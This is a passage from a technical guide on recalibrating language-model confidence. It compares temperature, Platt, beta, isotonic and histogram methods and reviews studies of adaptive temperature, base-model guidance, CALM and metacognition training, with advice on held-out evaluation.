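Beta calibration uses the three-parameter curve that Kull and colleagues derived, which can bend differently at each end. The calibration set therefore needs plenty of answers at both low and high confidence.

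For questions with K options, Dirichlet calibration multiplies the list of log-probabilities by a K × K matrix and adds K offsets, which gives 20 parameters to fit for four options and 110 for ten. With two options, it reduces to the beta formula. Mattei and Loureiro report that Guo and colleagues got better results from a single temperature than from a map with a similarly large number of parameters. Later researchers made these large maps competitive by penalizing extreme parameter values.

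Histogram binning assumes no formula for the curve. It replaces every probability in a bin with the share of that bin's events that happened. Isotonic regression, the basis of the CORP diagrams, derives the bins from the data and ensures that the corrected value never falls as the stated one rises. Either method can correct a step in the curve. If events happen 15% of the time in the low cluster and 85% in the high one, those rates become the corrected values.

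The table compares the five maps, with L for the stated log-odds. The data requirements are rough guides.

| Method | Corrected value | Numbers to fit | Labelled answers | Repairs | Doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Log-odds of L/T | 1 | 100 for a gross distortion, 1,000 for precision | Slope | One-sided shift |
| Platt scaling | Log-odds of aL + b | 2 | About 1,000 | Slope and shift | Ends that bend differently |
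| Beta calibration | Log-odds of a₁ ln p − a₂ ln(1 − p) + c | 3 | A few hundred near each end | Uneven ends | Steps |
| Isotonic regression | Share of events in each merged group | One per group | Thousands | Any rising curve | A drop, which it flattens |
| Histogram binning | Share of events in each bin | One per bin | About 400 per bin for ±4 points | Any shape, including a drop | Detail within a bin |

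Alur and colleagues compared several maps on their averaged forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction. They fitted each map once on the same benchmark, leaving out one forecast at a time, and once on an older set of questions.

| Map | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on older questions |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for the log-odds | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
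| Straight line through the probabilities | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

With the older questions, the multiplier's improvement was halved and isotonic regression's almost disappeared. A flexible map can overfit chance patterns in its calibration set. The fixed multiplier of √3, which needs no fitting, scored 0.1076. Alur and colleagues call it Platt scaling, but it has no intercept, so it is temperature scaling with a T of 0.58.

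### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

That multiplier makes forecasts worse if they aren't hedged. It turns a well-calibrated 80% into 92%, which worsens the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174. If the model's slope is 0.5, events at a stated 80% happen only 67% of the time, and the multiplier worsens the score from 0.240 to 0.285, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The risk is realistic, since the same multiplier improved averaged forecasts but worsened single runs of GPT-5.1.

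If events forecast at 30% happen 19% of the time, moving those forecasts to 19% lowers their average Brier penalty, even though it raises the penalty for each event that does happen from 0.49 to 0.66. Alur and colleagues warn that such corrections help only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%. That is true of each question taken alone, but nobody knows in advance which events will happen, so the decision to correct has to rest on frequencies.

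An analyst who describes the curve correctly but mistakes its cause can also choose a bad correction. In the earlier example of a filtered benchmark, selection cut the odds of being right to a sixth, so answers a calibrated model gave with 80% confidence were right 40% of the time. Platt scaling would fit those data perfectly, but on ordinary questions it would change a correct 80% to 40% and double the expected Brier score for those answers from 0.16 to 0.32.

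### A temperature that depends on the text

One temperature may not suit every kind of question, so in their 2024 paper on adaptive temperature scaling, Xie and colleagues let it vary. They add one layer that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal activations. They train this layer with a loss that rewards a higher probability for the model's top token when that token is right, and an even spread of probability over the vocabulary when it is wrong.

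A weight α balances the two. Suppose the layer could set the top token's probability freely, and that token was right 70% of the time. The loss would be lowest at a probability of about 70% when α is 0.5, but at about 61% when α is 0.6, so values above 0.5 favor underconfidence. In the experiments, an α of 0.6 improved results on MMLU but worsened them on TriviaQA.

The researchers fitted the layer on general instructions and responses, then tested it on other tasks. Llama-2-7b-Chat's ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.125 on MMLU, from 0.221 to 0.069 on TriviaQA and from 0.507 to 0.197 on TruthfulQA. A single temperature fitted on the same text lowered it only to 0.270, 0.187 and 0.492. This was a weak baseline, because most of the tokens used to fit it contained no factual answer. A temperature fitted on labelled questions might have come much closer to the layer's results.

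Some results were weaker. Qwen-7b-Chat's ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on the same questions, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Since accuracy didn't change, confidence must have become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The single temperature gave almost the same ECE (0.065) and a better Brier score (0.185).

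### The base model as a guide

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the base model's token probabilities, which are often well calibrated. The method chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

The two models must agree on the answer, though. Suppose the base model gives A 20% and B 60% on a four-option question, while the tuned model chooses A. No temperature can bring the tuned model's top answer below 25%, so fitting to this question alone would push the temperature toward infinity. Luo and colleagues found that including such questions made tuned models underconfident, so they fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. Those questions are probably easier than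 the rest, so the fitted temperature may be too low for the others.

Over 57 MMLU subjects, the method lowered average ECE from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, from 0.164 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.162 to 0.095 for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Temperatures fitted on labelled answers gave 0.097, 0.087, 0.086 and 0.084, respectively. Because the labelled sets were small, these results are stronger evidence that the guide works than that labels don't help.

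The guide doesn't have to be the base model from which the tuned model was trained. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B as the guide, and to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B. Gemma was better calibrated than Llama, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.095. An analyst should therefore check the guide's own curve on at least a few labelled questions, because its errors will carry over to the tuned model.

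Luo and colleagues also tested successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA. The table gives the ECE, along with the results of another label-free method, CAPE, which presents the options in several orders.

| Training so far | Uncorrected | Options reordered | Base model as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Then DPO | 0.251 | 0.156 | 0.054 |
| Then RLVR | 0.252 | 0.157 | 0.060 |

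Comparing checkpoints in the uncorrected column shows that DPO added ten points of calibration error and RLVR added almost none. Scaling by a single temperature then removed nearly all the error DPO had added, as we would expect if DPO had stretched all the log-odds by a similar factor.

### Removing a preference for a label

Reordering the options targets a model's preference for particular letters. If a model favors "A", each answer benefits in some orders and not in others, so averaging over the orders largely cancels the preference. The improvement in the table doesn't prove that such a preference caused the overconfidence, because averaging produces more moderate probabilities whenever a model's choice changes with the order, for whatever reason.

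Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues used on GPT-3, subtracts the log-odds that the model gives each label on meaningless text. For K labels, this requires estimating K − 1 offsets, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. It leaves the slope unchanged, so a model whose probabilities are also too extreme still needs temperature scaling.

### An offset for each source of questions

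A one-sided bias can differ between sources of questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a version of Platt scaling with an extra offset for each source s:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b + δ_s

ForecastBench has nine sources, so there are 11 numbers to fit. A penalty on the sum of the squared offsets keeps the offsets close to zero unless the data clearly support larger values. This helps with small sources, one of which supplied only 10 of the 400 questions.

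Murphy's measure is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). At a Brier score of about 0.09, a one-point gain in the index lowers the Brier score by about 0.006. In preliminary tests on the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the model saw the crowd's forecast and by 1.48 when it didn't. The version with offsets raised it by 0.98 and 1.80 points, respectively. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in the study, neither version gave a clear overall improvement.

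Murphy justifies the offsets by noting that the model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a statistics database. An offset can fix this only if the forecasts are too high for one source and too low for the other. If they are too extreme for one and too hedged for the other, each source needs its own slope.

### Building the correction into training

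A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CALM, a method that changes the model's weights using two objectives. The first trains the model on the log score after giving each token's raw score its own temperature and offset. The second adjusts those temperatures and offsets to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on separate questions. This is called bilevel optimization because the second objective depends on the result of the first.

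They used multiple-choice questions to test the method on four preference-tuned models. The table gives the ECE after fitting on questions like those in the test and after fitting on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, similar questions | CALM, similar questions | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
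| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

When fitted on questions similar to the test questions, a single temperature beat CALM on all four models. When fitted only on Alpaca, the temperature worsened calibration on two of the models, while CALM improved it on all four. But CALM reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the Llama model's average on five general tests fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. For free-text answers, Jin and colleagues trained on one trivia set and tested on another. CALM lowered the average error of sampled confidence from 0.085 to 0.067, but they report no temperature scaling result for this test.

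Raising entropy makes sense only for a model whose probabilities are too extreme. Entropy isn't a proper score, and the second objective would push a calibrated or hedged model further toward uniform guessing. Only the first objective would counteract that. The method also doesn't avoid labels entirely, since Jin and colleagues chose its settings for the lowest ECE, which takes labels to compute.

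Their single temperature left an error of 0.022 on similar questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues had fitted a temperature to the same Llama model and still found an ECE of 0.113, which suggested that DPO had stretched the model's confidence unevenly. The lower error makes that explanation less likely, and the 0.113 may have come from how Xiao's group fitted the temperature.

### What no monotone map can do

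A recalibration map is monotone if it never gives a lower corrected value to a higher stated probability. It then can't rank a right answer above a wrong one that had higher confidence. Temperature, Platt and beta scaling normally keep the order of two-option forecasts exactly, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can turn a wrong order into a tie but can't reverse it.

A recalibration map gives the same output to every answer with the same stated confidence. If a model states 90% for every answer and is right 60% of the time, the best map changes every 90% to 60%. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24, but the AUROC is still 0.5. The user learns the model's overall accuracy but still can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

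Questions with three or more options are a partial exception, because temperature scaling uses the probabilities of all the options, not just the highest. Suppose one question has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. With a T of 0.5, the top answers become 51% and 63%, so the second question now has the higher top probability. The order of the options within each question never changes.

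To improve the ranking in general, a correction needs information that the stated probability lacks. A temperature based on internal activations uses such information, as does a separate offset for each source. But extra information can also make the ranking worse, as the Llama-2-13b result shows.

### Changing the kind of confidence

When a model's stated confidence ranks answers poorly, another confidence measure may rank them better. The analyst can record stated, token-probability and sampled confidence for the same answers, compare their AUROCs, and fit a recalibration map to the measure with the highest AUROC.

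More computation doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among three extra responses on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, while agreement had 0.765 and 0.790. All three extra responses supported the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain. Three responses allow only four levels of agreement, so the 50 responses that Nakkiran and colleagues used might rank answers better.

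Stated confidence had its own weakness, which was that it varied between equivalent prompts. When Meyer and colleagues used such prompts to ask again about the same answers, it changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer would have changed.

### What a retrained model learns

If no kind of confidence ranks answers well, the remaining option is to retrain the model, with supervised fine-tuning on right and wrong answers or with calibration rewards. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a model learns from such training. They trained 10 open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. A small added output read the prediction from the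 model's activations. They tested the models on questions from topics that weren't in the training set.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this measure of accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but some of the improvement may come from reading activations instead of written numbers. On unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence followed something other than accuracy.

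Yax and colleagues compared it with answer consistency, defined as

1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts everything on one, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence was much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the level of chance. On arithmetic, trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

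They attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test questions were similar to the training questions, while the medical ones covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic answered science and medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as distance from the training set grew (correlation 0.49).

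Distance may not be the whole explanation, because a model's accuracy at arithmetic may also be easier to predict, for instance from the length of the numbers. Training and testing on the same medical specialties would help separate the two explanations.

A model retrained on one subject may still be confidently wrong on another. An analyst can compute consistency directly from the token probabilities of the options, so on unfamiliar topics retraining may add little beyond what rescaling those probabilities would achieve.

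The table matches each shape to the simplest correction likely to work.

| Shape or pattern | Correction to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse S | Temperature above 1 | A shift that the temperature can't repair |
| S | Temperature below 1 | Applying a correction for averaged forecasts to single runs |
| Bow to one side | Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 | A shift that came from the choice of test questions |
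| S or inverse S, plus a bow | Platt scaling | Too few answers to estimate both numbers |
| Ends that bend differently | Beta calibration | Few answers at one end |
| Step | Isotonic regression, or one bin per cluster | No ranking within a cluster |
| A drop at 100% | Histogram binning with a separate bin for 100% | Mistaking a chance dip for a real one |
| Shifts that differ by source | Platt scaling with an offset per source | Sources that need different slopes |
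| Preference for a label | Contextual calibration or reordered options | Over-extremity that remains |
| The same confidence for every answer | Another kind of confidence, then retraining | Confident errors on new topics |

### Checks on new data

The analyst should fit the map on some questions and test it on others. Splitting individual records at random isn't enough. Murphy's 791 outcomes came from only 355 distinct questions, some of which appeared with several dates. His calibration test left out one record at a time, so the data used to fit the map could include the same question with another date. He acknowledges that this may make the results too optimistic. With language models, all paraphrases of a question and all repeated responses to it should stay on the same side of the split.

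If users will ask about new subjects, the test data should also include whole subjects or sources left out of the fitting data. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the temperature fitted on Alpaca raised the Llama model's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. A test on more Alpaca data might not have revealed this failure.

The analyst then compares scores before and after correction on the held-out questions. ECE on the fitting data is useless here because isotonic regression and histogram binning set each group's value to its observed frequency, which always makes that ECE zero. A Brier or log score shows whether the forecasts improved overall, and AUROC shows whether the ranking got worse. Resampling the questions, as in the comparison of checkpoints, shows whether chance could explain the difference. Plotting the corrected curve also helps, because a remaining bend means the map had the wrong shape.

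A recalibration map fits one version of a model and one way of using it. Suppose a model has a slope of 0.5 and its users correct this with a temperature of 2. If the developer then releases a calibrated version, the old map turns its correct 80% into 67% and raises the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.178. A new prompt, or a change in the number of runs that users average, can have a similar effect. An analyst can catch this by fitting a slope and an intercept to the corrected forecasts on recent questions. The slope should be close to 1 and the intercept close to 0. In this example the slope would be 2, and about 100 new answers would usually be enough to show that the map needs refitting.
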